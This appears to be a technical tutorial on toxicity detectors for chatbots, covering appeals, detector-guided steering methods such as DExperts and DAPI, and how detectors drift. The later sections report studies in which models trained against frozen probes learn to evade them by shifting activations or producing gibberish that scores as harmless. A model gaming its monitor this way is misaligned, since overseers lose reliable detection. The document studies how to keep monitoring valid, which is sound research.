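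Human review suits messages that can wait. Vasserman describes news sites and forums using Perspective to flag comments for their moderators. Human review is too slow for live chat, and even if moderators review chats afterwards, the volume can be a problem. At one minute per flag, checking the flagged replies out of a million would take 20 hours at the strict threshold and about 180 hours at the loose one. Human review also means a stranger reads part of a private conversation.

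For insults, the system can reasonably go back and try again once or twice before withholding the reply. For weapons instructions, it should withhold the reply at the first flag, because even part of an answer could do serious harm.

### Telling users and letting them object

If a system withholds a reply, it should say that an automatic check did so and name the rule, such as "insulting language". A vague error message leads users to think the service is broken, and a message worded like an ordinary refusal hides the detector's role. When the rule concerns weapons, the notice shouldn't give the exact score or the phrase that triggered the flag, because attackers could use them to find wording that passes. If the system rewrites a reply, it should say so too, because otherwise the user can't know that something is missing.

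For possible insults, the simplest remedy is a button that shows the reply anyway. The person most likely to be hurt is the one who chooses to read it, though this would be a poor option in a service for children. For more dangerous material, users need a way to request a review, which should work as follows:

1. The system saves the conversation, the withheld reply, the score, the threshold and the detector's version, with the user's consent to a person reading them.
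2. A reviewer applies the written labelling rule before seeing the score, so that the score doesn't influence the decision.
3. If the flag was wrong, the user gets the reply and an explanation.
4. The corrected example goes into the next training or test set as a hard negative.

Developers should also compare how often reviewers overturn flags for different groups and languages. But they can't use the number of appeals to estimate the false positive rate. If the strict threshold produces 500 false alarms per million replies and one affected user in ten appeals, developers learn about only 50 of the false alarms. The users who appeal may also be unusually confident, or fluent in the language of the appeal form, so reviewers need to read a random sample of uncontested flags as well.

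## Steering generation with a detector

Steering makes a model less likely to write toxic text by changing either its next-token probabilities or the activations that produce them. Filters, by contrast, act on text the model has already written. Nearly all the toxicity results below come from GPT-2, which continues text but can't reliably follow instructions, so they are more useful for understanding the methods than for predicting their effect on a current chatbot.

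### Reweighting the next token

Suppose the chatbot has written "Because", and the likely next tokens are "you", "the" and "line". The developer wants each token's probability among the replies that turn out non-toxic. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(token | non-toxic) = p(token) · p(non-toxic | token) / p(non-toxic)

where every term also depends on the prompt and the reply so far. The denominator is the same for every token, so the system can multiply the first two terms and rescale the products to add up to 1. The first term comes from the language model and the second from a detector.

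| Next token | Model's probability | Detector's probability of a non-toxic reply | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| "line" | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The products add up to 0.56, which is the model's own chance of finishing this reply without toxicity. If the detector's probabilities were exactly right, drawing every token this way would produce the same mix of replies as rejection sampling (writing whole replies and discarding the toxic ones), without having to discard any.

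Real detectors are not exact, and developers usually add a strength setting λ:

p(token | non-toxic) ∝ p(token) · p(non-toxic | token)^λ

| λ | "you" | "the" | "line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Setting λ to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and moderate values suppress "you" more firmly. At 20, the detector's slight preference for "line" over "the" overrides the language model's preference for "the". The detector's gap between 0.90 and 0.95 may well be noise, so strong steering can end up choosing words based on the detector's errors. Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that any such multiplier also departs from the Bayesian derivation, and they don't use one.

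### Where the detector's term comes from

The formula uses the probability that the finished reply will be non-toxic, but a detector trained on finished comments would probably just rate the opening "Because you" as harmless so far. Yang and Klein train a detector to predict the outcome by cutting each labelled text after every token and giving each resulting prefix the label of the whole text. These copied labels suit forecasting, though they are a problem for a detector meant to flag an insult when it appears. If half the replies that begin "Because you" end in an insult, 0.5 is the correct forecast for that opening.

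The forecast depends on who finishes the text. Forum users and a chatbot may continue "Because you" very differently, so the training texts should come from the model that the developer wants to steer. For their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from a version of GPT-2. The task was to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. The steered model succeeded 44 per cent of the time, a fine-tuned model 21 per cent, and the unsteered model never. Shakespeare's own lines passed the same automatic check 45 per cent of the time. Steering raised average perplexity from 44 to 71. Yang and Klein also tested the method on topic and formality, but not on toxicity.

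Scoring every possible next token this way is expensive, because the detector has to run once per candidate. Yang and Klein score only the model's 200 most likely tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid the problem by using a small language model as the detector. They fine-tune it on comments from a Jigsaw competition, each marked at the start as toxic or non-toxic. At each step the small model runs twice, once with each mark, and gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns each pair into a score. If both classes are equally common and the reply so far fits both equally well, the score is

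p(non-toxic | token) = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

where P⁺ is the token's probability under the non-toxic mark and P⁻ its probability under the toxic one.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. They skip the conversion into a score and multiply by the ratio of the two probabilities:

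p_steered(token) ∝ p(token) · (P⁺/P⁻)^α

In terms of logits, this adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the base model's logit for each token. These invented probabilities reproduce the detector scores in the first example:

| Next token | P⁻ (toxic) | P⁺ (non-toxic) | Score P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻) | Ratio P⁺/P⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "the" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 9 |
| "line" | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 19 |

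The score can't exceed 1, but the ratio has no upper limit, so the ratio separates "the" from "line" far more sharply. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose, "line" gets a steered probability of 0.75 and "you" gets almost none. To stop a huge ratio from promoting a nonsensical token, they drop every token outside the base model's most likely set before applying the ratio.

The contrast between two models matters because a model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments learns to write like a commenter as well as to be polite. When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from this expert, it was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2's. Subtracting the anti-expert cancels the commenting style the two models share and leaves mostly the difference in toxicity.

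The oldest of the four methods, *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), differs in using the detector to change the language model's activations. The detector is a single-layer classifier trained on those activations. Before each new token, the system calculates how to change the activations stored for earlier tokens to raise log p(non-toxic) (the gradient), and moves them a small step in that direction. It repeats this 3 to 10 times, then recomputes the next-token probabilities. PPLM is therefore intended to follow the Bayesian formula, but it works by changing activations and uses the detector's term only through its gradient.

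All this recalculation makes PPLM slow. Krause and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds per token for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and no steering, 0.095 seconds with their own method and 3.1 seconds with PPLM. At those speeds, a 400-token reply would take 24 seconds, 38 seconds and about 21 minutes, respectively.

### What these methods achieved on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (1,000 for PPLM), generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective and measured their perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2.

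| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on the least toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most and kept the text fairly fluent. It needed only about 650 comments for each of the two added models, and three minutes of fine-tuning, to reduce toxicity about as much as GeDi did. Smaller added models reduced toxicity just as well, to 11.8 per cent, but perplexity rose to 38.2. The method can also steer a model through an API that returns token probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small version of GPT-3, with access to only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1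 per cent.

Human raters saw a much smaller difference. They compared pairs of continuations and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than the reverse. Both results can be true because the figures in the table are for the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters compared single ones. If every prompt were equally risky, a 52 per cent chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that only about 3 per cent of single continuations were toxic, so both texts in most pairs would be harmless. The table therefore makes the change look larger than a user would notice in one reply.

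Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 samples per model. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4. Different prompts and sampling methods may explain why the other study reported a perplexity of 60, which seems inconsistent with these ratings. A method can also score badly on perplexity simply because it avoids words to which a model assigns high probability.

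The results for PPLM depend even more on the prompts. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on strings that attackers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text, and steering cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10 to 6 per cent for Asian people and from 12 to 4 per cent for Jewish people, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent for Black people, though the rise may be due to chance. A developer who tested PPLM only on the attack strings would have greatly overestimated its effect on the 1,000 ordinary prompts in the table.

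### Subtracting a direction from the activations

A probe's weight vector is a direction in the space of activations, and so is the difference between the average activations of toxic and harmless text. To steer with one, the developer scales it to length 1, calls it u, and subtracts a multiple of it as the model writes:

h′ = h − αu

For an activation h = (2, 1) and a toxicity direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection u·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 measures how far the activation lies along the toxicity direction. Subtracting αu with a strength α of 1.5 gives (1.1, −0.2), whose projection is 0.5. The subtraction doesn't change the activation at right angles to u, so any information stored in those directions survives. The method requires one subtraction per token at each steered layer, with no second model or gradients.

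In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues took such a direction from a probe trained on Jigsaw's comments and used it to suppress toxic output from a language model. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) argue in *DAPI* that a single direction is too crude. Of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, 8,449 are labelled obscene and only 478 are labelled as threats, so a probe trained on all the comments mostly learns what obscene comments and insults have in common.

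Their method fits five directions, for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic text. An extra term in the training loss keeps the directions apart:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ |cos(w_i, w_j)|

The sum runs over every pair of directions, and λ is 0.01. At each token, the system averages the last-layer activations of all tokens so far and finds the direction with the highest cosine similarity to that average. If that similarity is negative, the system does not steer. Otherwise it subtracts the direction, adjusting the strength at each token.

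The researchers tested steering on 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, chosen because they provoke toxic text. They scored the replies for toxicity with Perspective and measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages.

| Method, on GPT-2 Large | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.415 | 18.77 |
| Activation difference between two contrasting prompts | 0.332 | 22.31 |
| Single probe direction | 0.224 | 20.11 |
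| DExperts | 0.149 | 58.18 |
| DAPI | 0.089 | 18.78 |

The drop from 0.415 to 0.089 is the paper's headline reduction of 78.5 per cent. On FairPrism, another dataset of prompts, toxicity fell by 37 per cent, from 0.230 to 0.146.

The claim that fluency is nearly unchanged rests on weak evidence. Most Wikipedia passages contain nothing toxic, and the system usually does nothing on such text. With the direction for "other" toxic text removed, perplexity matched the unsteered model's to four decimal places, so steering probably never acted on those passages. The test shows that the system rarely changes encyclopedia articles, but it barely measures how well the steered replies read. In a small but more informative human evaluation, four language-processing experts compared continuations for 100 prompts and rated the steered text as natural as GPT-2's and less toxic.

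The results also don't fit the explanation about rare categories very well. A single direction still worked on the rare categories, cutting toxicity by 41 per cent on threats and 32 per cent on identity-based hate, compared with 48 per cent on obscene prompts and 47 per cent on insults. Using several directions increased the reduction on insults, a common category, to 71 per cent. When the "other" direction was left out of the set, average toxicity was 0.274, higher than with a single direction. Much of the benefit of using several directions apparently came from covering toxic text that fits none of the named categories.

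### What the direction does to words

Cho and colleagues subtract the direction at the last layer, where the model turns its activation into a logit for each token by taking the dot product with that token's vector, e. If nothing else happens in between, subtracting αw changes every logit by a fixed amount:

new logit = old logit − α(e·w)

The penalty α(e·w) doesn't depend on the conversation. Steering at this layer with one direction therefore gives each word a fixed penalty, and DAPI switches between five such sets of penalties. These penalties could suppress "idiot" but would do little about "A child could have found this bug, but I suppose you tried", because no word in that sentence is insulting on its own. Subtracting a direction at a lower layer can have subtler effects, since the remaining layers process the changed activation together with the context.

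The researchers printed the tokens closest to each direction. The tokens for the single probe are all swearwords, and those for threats include "kill" and "stabbing". The tokens for identity-based hate are "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", none of which is an insult. Subtracting that direction makes the model less likely to mention gay people at all. This may explain some of the measured reduction in identity-based hate, because Perspective has a history of giving high scores to harmless sentences that contain such words.

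### Why a direction that detects need not control

A probe can detect toxicity using any direction in the activations that correlates with it, but steering along that direction only works if the rest of the model uses it. Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, and the model adds three times the first to the logit of "idiot" and ignores the second. Activations average (1, 1) for insulting replies and (0, 0) for harmless ones, but the first coordinate is much noisier. A well-fitted probe will therefore put nearly all its weight on the second coordinate, and it may detect insults almost perfectly. Subtracting 1 from that coordinate turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), which lowers the probe's score to about the level of a harmless reply but doesn't change the logit of "idiot".

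The opposite problem is a direction that controls too much, such as one that overlaps with the direction for informal speech.

Toxicity poses a further problem because the prompt's toxicity is separate from the reply's. Waldis and colleagues report causal as well as correlational evidence that models write less toxic text when their activations carry more information about the prompt's toxicity. A model may need that information to answer a hostile message calmly, in which case erasing a direction that detects hostile prompts could make replies worse. However, the same study found that direct preference optimisation made a model less toxic while removing much of its information about toxicity.

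The best layer for detection may be a poor one for steering. Waldis and colleagues found toxicity most strongly encoded in the lower layers of the models they studied. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Large, steering at the first of 36 layers reduced average toxicity to 0.356, compared with 0.089 at the last. The two studies used different models, and Cho and colleagues' comparison probably favours the last layer because the probes were trained on activations from that layer. Even so, a probe's AUC is not a good basis for choosing the steering layer.

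A direct test takes a few hundred prompts:

1. Steer at several strengths and in both directions. Subtracting more should produce fewer insults, and adding the direction should produce more. (The same trick would let someone make a model abusive on purpose, a risk that both Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues acknowledge.)
2. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length. Any large push can reduce insults by garbling the text, so only the difference between the two counts as control.
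3. Remove the direction completely, with h − (u·h)u. If insults continue, the model has another way to produce them.
4. Have people grade the replies, or use a detector trained on other data. The steering probe can't serve as the judge, because subtracting αu lowers its logit by α‖w‖ whatever the model then writes.
5. Compare directions at equal fluency. One that halves the insults and leaves the answers useful is better than one that removes them all by making the model incoherent.

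### How steered text goes wrong

Dathathri and colleagues explain that steering can produce odd text that no person would write, because it pushes the model towards whatever the detector scores highest, and the detector learned from ordinary text. To limit this, they penalise moving the next-token probabilities far from the unsteered model's, and they mix the steered probabilities with the original ones. They also generate several samples and discard the repetitive ones. When they steered for positive or negative sentiment without choosing among samples, human fluency ratings still fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Selecting the best of several steered samples raised the ratings to 3.29.

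Text with a low perplexity can still be repetitive, because a loop such as "the list the list the list" is very predictable. Researchers therefore also count distinct word sequences and divide by the length of the text. In Liu and colleagues' study, this figure for three-word sequences was 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.84 for full DExperts, but 0.73 for the version with only an anti-expert. Steering away from undesired text without a model of desired text to steer towards seems to make the output more repetitive.

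Short tests miss some of this damage. The DExperts and DAPI experiments both stopped after 20 tokens. If steering causes a wrong or awkward word once in 100 tokens, a 20-token continuation has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, while a 400-token reply has a 98 per cent chance and contains four on average. One wrong word in the middle of an explanation can also lead to errors throughout the rest of it.

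Fluency scores don't measure whether a model avoids certain topics, since a chatbot that never mentions gay people can still write perfect sentences. The developer has to ask it about such subjects and compare the answers with and without steering, including in African American English, where earlier detoxification methods worsened the model's predictions most.

Steering can also reduce general ability. In the earlier experiment with 4chan data, strong steering raised the clean model's perplexity by about a third. The developer of a programming chatbot should therefore run the usual tests of programming ability with steering switched on.

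### Steering only when a detector fires

If one reply in 1,000 is toxic, steering every reply alters 999 harmless ones to improve one. Some of the harmless replies need the words that steering suppresses. For example, a user may ask whether a colleague's message was abusive, and a useful answer has to quote it.

Conditional activation steering limits the damage by adding a detector as a switch:

h′ = h − αu if the detector's score is above the threshold, and h′ = h otherwise

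At the loose threshold from the earlier example, the system would steer 900 of the 1,000 toxic replies in a million and 9,990 of the harmless ones, whereas steering every reply would alter all 999,000 harmless ones. Most developers would not accept blocking 9,990 good answers, but they may accept slightly altering them, so the switch can use a lower threshold than a filter would. The real error rates would be worse than in this example, because it assumed that the detector had read the finished reply, and a switch has to turn steering on before the insult appears.

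DAPI has a simple version of this switch, since it steers only when a direction matches the activations. When Cho and colleagues removed the switch and steered at every token, perplexity on the Wikipedia passages rose from 18.8 to 21.9, and average toxicity on the test prompts rose from 0.089 to 0.145. It isn't clear why extra steering made the replies more toxic. Perhaps subtracting a direction that the activation already points away from pushes the activation into a region where the model behaves unpredictably.

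A gentler option is to cap the projection instead of switching steering on and off. The system subtracts only the excess over a limit c:

h′ = h − max(0, u·h − c) · u

With c = 0.5, steering still subtracts 1.5u from the activation (2, 1), but it leaves an activation with a projection of 0.3 unchanged. The developer can set c from the projections in ordinary harmless replies, so that steering never lowers a projection below the levels found in those replies.

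A developer can apply the same kind of cap to a single sparse autoencoder feature, which is a narrower target. If feature i has direction d_i and activity z_i, the system subtracts (z_i − c)d_i whenever z_i exceeds c, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the earlier example, a feature for insults aimed at the reader averaged 2.1 on toxic replies and 0.1 on harmless ones. Capping it at 0.1 would change the toxic replies a lot and most harmless ones very little. Before using the feature, the developer can also read the texts on which it is active, and might notice that it responds to any mention of gay people. But selecting a feature for this gap shows only that it detects toxic replies well, so the developer still has to test whether capping it controls the output, as with a probe direction.

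### Comparing steering with an instruction or a filter

Developers can also simply tell an instruction-following chatbot to stay polite even when the user is rude, which is much easier than steering it with a detector. None of the toxicity experiments with PPLM, GeDi, DExperts or DAPI compared steering with such an instruction, and the comparison would have meant little for GPT-2, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. Their results therefore don't show how much steering would add to a well-trained chatbot with a sensible instruction. Steering may add very little, because such a chatbot rarely insults anyone anyway.

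One advantage of steering over an instruction is that a user may get the model to ignore an instruction by arguing against it or prolonging the conversation, but can't remove a subtraction from the model's activations. A test of whether this helps in practice would compare four versions of the same chatbot on hostile conversations: no protection, instruction only, steering only, and both.

On non-toxic prompts, Welbl and colleagues used rejection sampling with up to four drafts to cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 44 to 5 per cent, while DExperts cut it from 52 to 13 per cent. The models and settings differ, so this doesn't prove that filtering is better, but rejection sampling is clearly competitive, even though it is older and simpler. It also leaves the wording of each draft to the unsteered model. DExperts with full-size added models runs three large models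 for every token, which takes roughly as much compute as generating three drafts.

Steering looks most useful when the system shows text as the model writes it and can't retract it, or when so many drafts are toxic that a filter would reject most of them. For an ordinary chatbot, a developer should probably start with an instruction and a filter, and add conditional steering only if insults still get through.

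### When the grader shares the detector's mistakes

Perspective graded the main results for both DExperts and DAPI. Hartmann and colleagues call such evaluation circular when the same tool also shaped the training data, and they wrongly list DExperts as a method trained on labels that Perspective generated. Liu and colleagues trained their two models on comments labelled by people, from a public Jigsaw competition. They used Perspective to select training data only for the comparison model that received further training on the least toxic web text. That model's evaluation was circular, but the model still did worse than DExperts.

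A looser form of circularity remains, because the annotators who labelled those comments followed Perspective's guidelines, and Perspective was trained on labels of the same kind. Cho and colleagues likewise trained their probes on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and they used Perspective to sort the test prompts into categories and then to grade the replies. If the steering method and the grader are both trained on labels that mark crude words as toxic but not polite contempt, the method will learn to produce polite contempt and the grader will score it as non-toxic.

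Suppose GPT-2 writes 80 crude and 20 polite insults in 1,000 replies, and the grader flags 95 per cent of the crude ones and 10 per cent of the polite ones. Steering removes 72 of the crude insults, but half of those 72 replies become polite insults.

| | Crude insults | Polite insults | All insults | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 80 | 20 | 100 | 78 |
| After steering | 8 | 56 | 64 | 13 |

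Toxicity fell by 83 per cent according to the grader's scores but actually fell by 36 per cent, and no one could detect the difference from those scores alone.

Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic. A steering method scored in 2023 would therefore have looked much better than a baseline scored in 2020, even if the method did nothing. After Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rescore the old outputs to check.

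An independent evaluation should start with human raters, who read steered and unsteered replies in random order, without knowing which is which, and apply a written labelling rule. Their sample should include replies that the automatic grader considers safe, because polite insults would be among them. With 64 insults in 1,000 replies, as in the example, a random sample of 300 would contain about 19, enough to show that a grader's count of 13 in 1,000 is too low.

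An automatic grader is still useful for larger comparisons, provided its training labels come from different annotators and a different labelling scheme than those used for the steering method. Hartmann and colleagues recommend calibrated open-weight classifiers with fixed versions, used alongside human labels. If a language model does the grading, they recommend disclosing its instructions in full. Researchers should score all methods on the same day with the same version of the grader, and publish the replies so that others can grade them again. The test prompts should also include ordinary questions and sensitive but harmless ones. Replies should be as long as the chatbot normally writes, and each should get a separate rating for whether it answers the question.

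## Keeping a detector valid when the model or the language changes

A developer tests a detector on one model's replies, written in the language of one period. The detector's error rates can change when the developer trains the model against it, replaces the model or updates the detector. They can also change when people start using words in new ways.

### Training a model against its own detector

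Because a toxicity detector gives every reply a number, a developer can fine-tune the model to lower that number. Training follows whatever lowers the score, though, and writing fewer insults is only one way to do that. Suppose a linear probe gives toxic replies an average logit of 3 and harmless ones −3, the threshold is 0, and 20 per cent of replies are toxic. Any of these changes would lower the average logit:

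| Result of fine-tuning | Logit, toxic replies | Logit, harmless replies | Share toxic | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | −3 | 20% | −1.8 |
| The model writes fewer insults | 3 | −3 | 5% | −2.7 |
| Toxic replies no longer register on the probe | −3 | −3 | 20% | −3.0 |
| All activations shift away from the probe's direction | −2 | −8 | 20% | −6.8 |

Writing fewer insults is the only change that helps users, but it lowers the detector's average score the least. The model can also easily learn to shift its activations by a constant. Subtracting δw from every activation lowers every logit by δ‖w‖², and later layers can compensate for the shift, so the text may stay almost the same.

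After such a shift, the probe misses most insults at the old threshold, but its AUC is unchanged, so moving the threshold to −5 fixes the problem. If the probe's scores no longer distinguish toxic replies from non-toxic ones, the developer has to fit a new probe, which works only if the activations separate the two classes along another direction.

#### Toxicity probes as a training signal

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training, to score lower on toxicity probes. They fitted each probe to 500 labelled replies. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, using the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest as the rejected answer. In a control run, they chose the pairs with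 a text classifier instead of a probe.

To test whether diverse probes are harder to fool, they also averaged the scores of ten probes, each trained on different replies. The ten weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. In the table, the held-out probes were trained before the fine-tuning but not used in it, and the retrained probes were trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

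| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies (23% before) | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes that chose the pairs kept an AUC of at least 0.977, so the model had not learned to evade them. Training with the text classifier degraded the probes more than training with the probes themselves did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training favors preserving the difference between toxic and harmless activations when that difference determines which replies the model should prefer.

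The evidence for this is weak. Each condition was run once, and toxicity was measured on 100 replies. If the AUCs come from the same 100 replies, the AUC of 0.770 is based on 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.09. The text classifier also scored the replies, which favours the model it helped train.

In another experiment, they trained the model directly on 10,000 toxic comments and added a penalty:

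loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p

Here p is the toxicity probability from a frozen probe. The goal was for the model to learn from toxic text without picking up its tone. Training raised the share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 per cent without the penalty and to 35 per cent with it, whether the penalty used one probe or cycled through ten. The penalty may have had no effect, since training without it gave 40 per cent in a separate comparison, and raising λ from 1 to 1,000 brought no steady improvement. With the penalty, the single training probe had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it, and retrained probes reached 0.973.

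Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can retrain probes has little need for a diverse set of them. The penalty experiment supports this, but in the preference experiment ten probes preserved detection better than one. Retrained probes also did slightly worse than held-out ones in every condition of that experiment, perhaps because the less toxic model produced fewer toxic replies to train them on.

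#### Refitting the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests, on larger models, whether refitting the probe after every training step stops the model from evading it. The paper studies dishonesty and compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity. The harmful-request experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a version of Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse.

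At each of 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests. The probe scored every token of the replies, and training minimised

loss = average over tokens of Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k) + β · KL

The first term is zero once every logit z_k is below −1. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary tasks have moved from the original model's, so it discourages unrelated changes. A linear probe has a single logit, but the researchers also built detectors with 16 boundaries, which flag a token if any of the 16 logits is positive. The harmless region is then a polytope, a shape with many flat sides. In the main version, the boundaries apply to non-linear features of the activations.

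In one study, researchers refitted a probe by running the same 1,500 labelled replies from BeaverTails through the changed model and training the probe further on the new activations. This required no new labels.

With a frozen probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless replies had both crossed the fixed boundary but were still separable, as in the last row of the first table. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell much further, and the probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every step worked about as well as updating the old one.

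Extra boundaries helped in some cases. On Llama, 16 non-linear boundaries gave less harmful replies than one linear probe at the same level of general ability. On Mistral, varying the number from 1 to 64 made little difference. For honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and measured it on 100 prompts from MASK:

| Refitted detector used in training | Honesty score |
|---|---|
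| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear boundaries | 0.70 |
| 16 linear boundaries | 0.75 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.05, and the researchers seem to have picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts. The improvement is probably real, but the ranking of the three detectors is uncertain.

Replies could also score low on harmfulness and still be bad. In the selected versions of the models, at most 1 per cent of replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other replies, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The honesty training didn't have this effect, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent. A developer who trains against a toxicity probe should therefore check that the model answers hostile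 users sensibly, not just that it stops insulting them.

#### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, new probes could usually still detect the behaviour after training. In the later study, their AUC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90 after training against refitted probes, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it stayed at 0.98 or above. But the harmfulness AUCs were measured on replies from the BeaverTails dataset, so they are evidence that the models still represent harm in text they are given, not that a probe would catch harmful replies the trained models write themselves.

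Frozen probes reduced toxicity by more than a third in the preference experiment but failed in the later study, probably because the two studies used the probe's score differently in training. Preference training uses the score only to choose between finished replies. In the later study, the loss gives the exact direction in the model's activations that lowers the score. Wehner and Fritz's penalty also worked this way, and it barely reduced toxicity. The models and behaviours differed too, so a direct comparison on one model would be more convincing.

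A developer who trains against a probe should refit it as training proceeds and judge the result with human labels. It is also sensible to keep a different kind of detector, such as a text classifier, out of the training.

### Replacing the model

When a developer switches to a new model, the labelled examples are usually the most valuable part of the old detector.

| Part of the detector | What to do for the new model |
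|---|---|
| Labelling rule | reuse |
| Labelled texts | reuse, and add replies from the new model |
| Labels for deception | run the new model and label its answers again |
| Activations, with their averages and standard deviations | compute again |
| Probe weights, layer and pooling rule | fit and choose again |
| Text classifier or guard model | reuse, but measure its error rates again |
| Threshold and calibration curve | set again |

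A probe needs new weights when the model changes because the new model's vectors may have a different length, and even if they don't, its coordinates don't correspond to the old model's. Tsatsos's probes did transfer between models built from the same base model, but they flagged more harmless prompts on some of them, so even a related model needs a new threshold. Refitting takes little work, since one pass over the old labelled texts produces the new activations.

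Testing on old examples can still overstate how well a probe works on the new model. If the previous model wrote crude insults and the new one is sarcastic, the probe could score well on the old replies and miss most of the new ones. The developer should therefore label some of the new model's replies before relying on the test results.

A text classifier keeps its weights, but its precision falls if the new model writes fewer toxic replies, because the base rate is lower.

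Smaller changes to a model can also make a detector less accurate. Compressing Llama 2 more than halved the true positive rate of MULI, the detector that uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Developers should retest the detector after they compress a model, fine-tune it or rewrite its system prompt. For a large change, they can run the old and new systems on the same requests for a week or two and have people label the replies on which the detectors disagree.

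### When the detector changes without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and told users that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on published results. *RealToxicityPrompts* came with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier, and the researchers rescored the same texts in February 2023.

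| | Published | Rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49 per cent fall in toxic prompts, although these counts give 46 per cent. The new version was probably better, because many of the largest changes were corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The new version also gave higher scores to several prompts with creatively spelled obscenities.

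The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark to which researchers keep adding models, stored each model's toxicity result from when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result, though the least toxic models barely moved. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent.

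Research on detoxification had the same problem. The UDDIA method had a published score of 33.2 per cent for expected maximum toxicity (the average over prompts of the highest score among 25 continuations). The same texts scored 23.6 per cent a few months later. The baseline scores came from a 2021 paper, so the original comparison mixed scores from two versions of Perspective. When the researchers rescored everything together, UDDIA looked worse relative to most of the other methods than in the published comparison.

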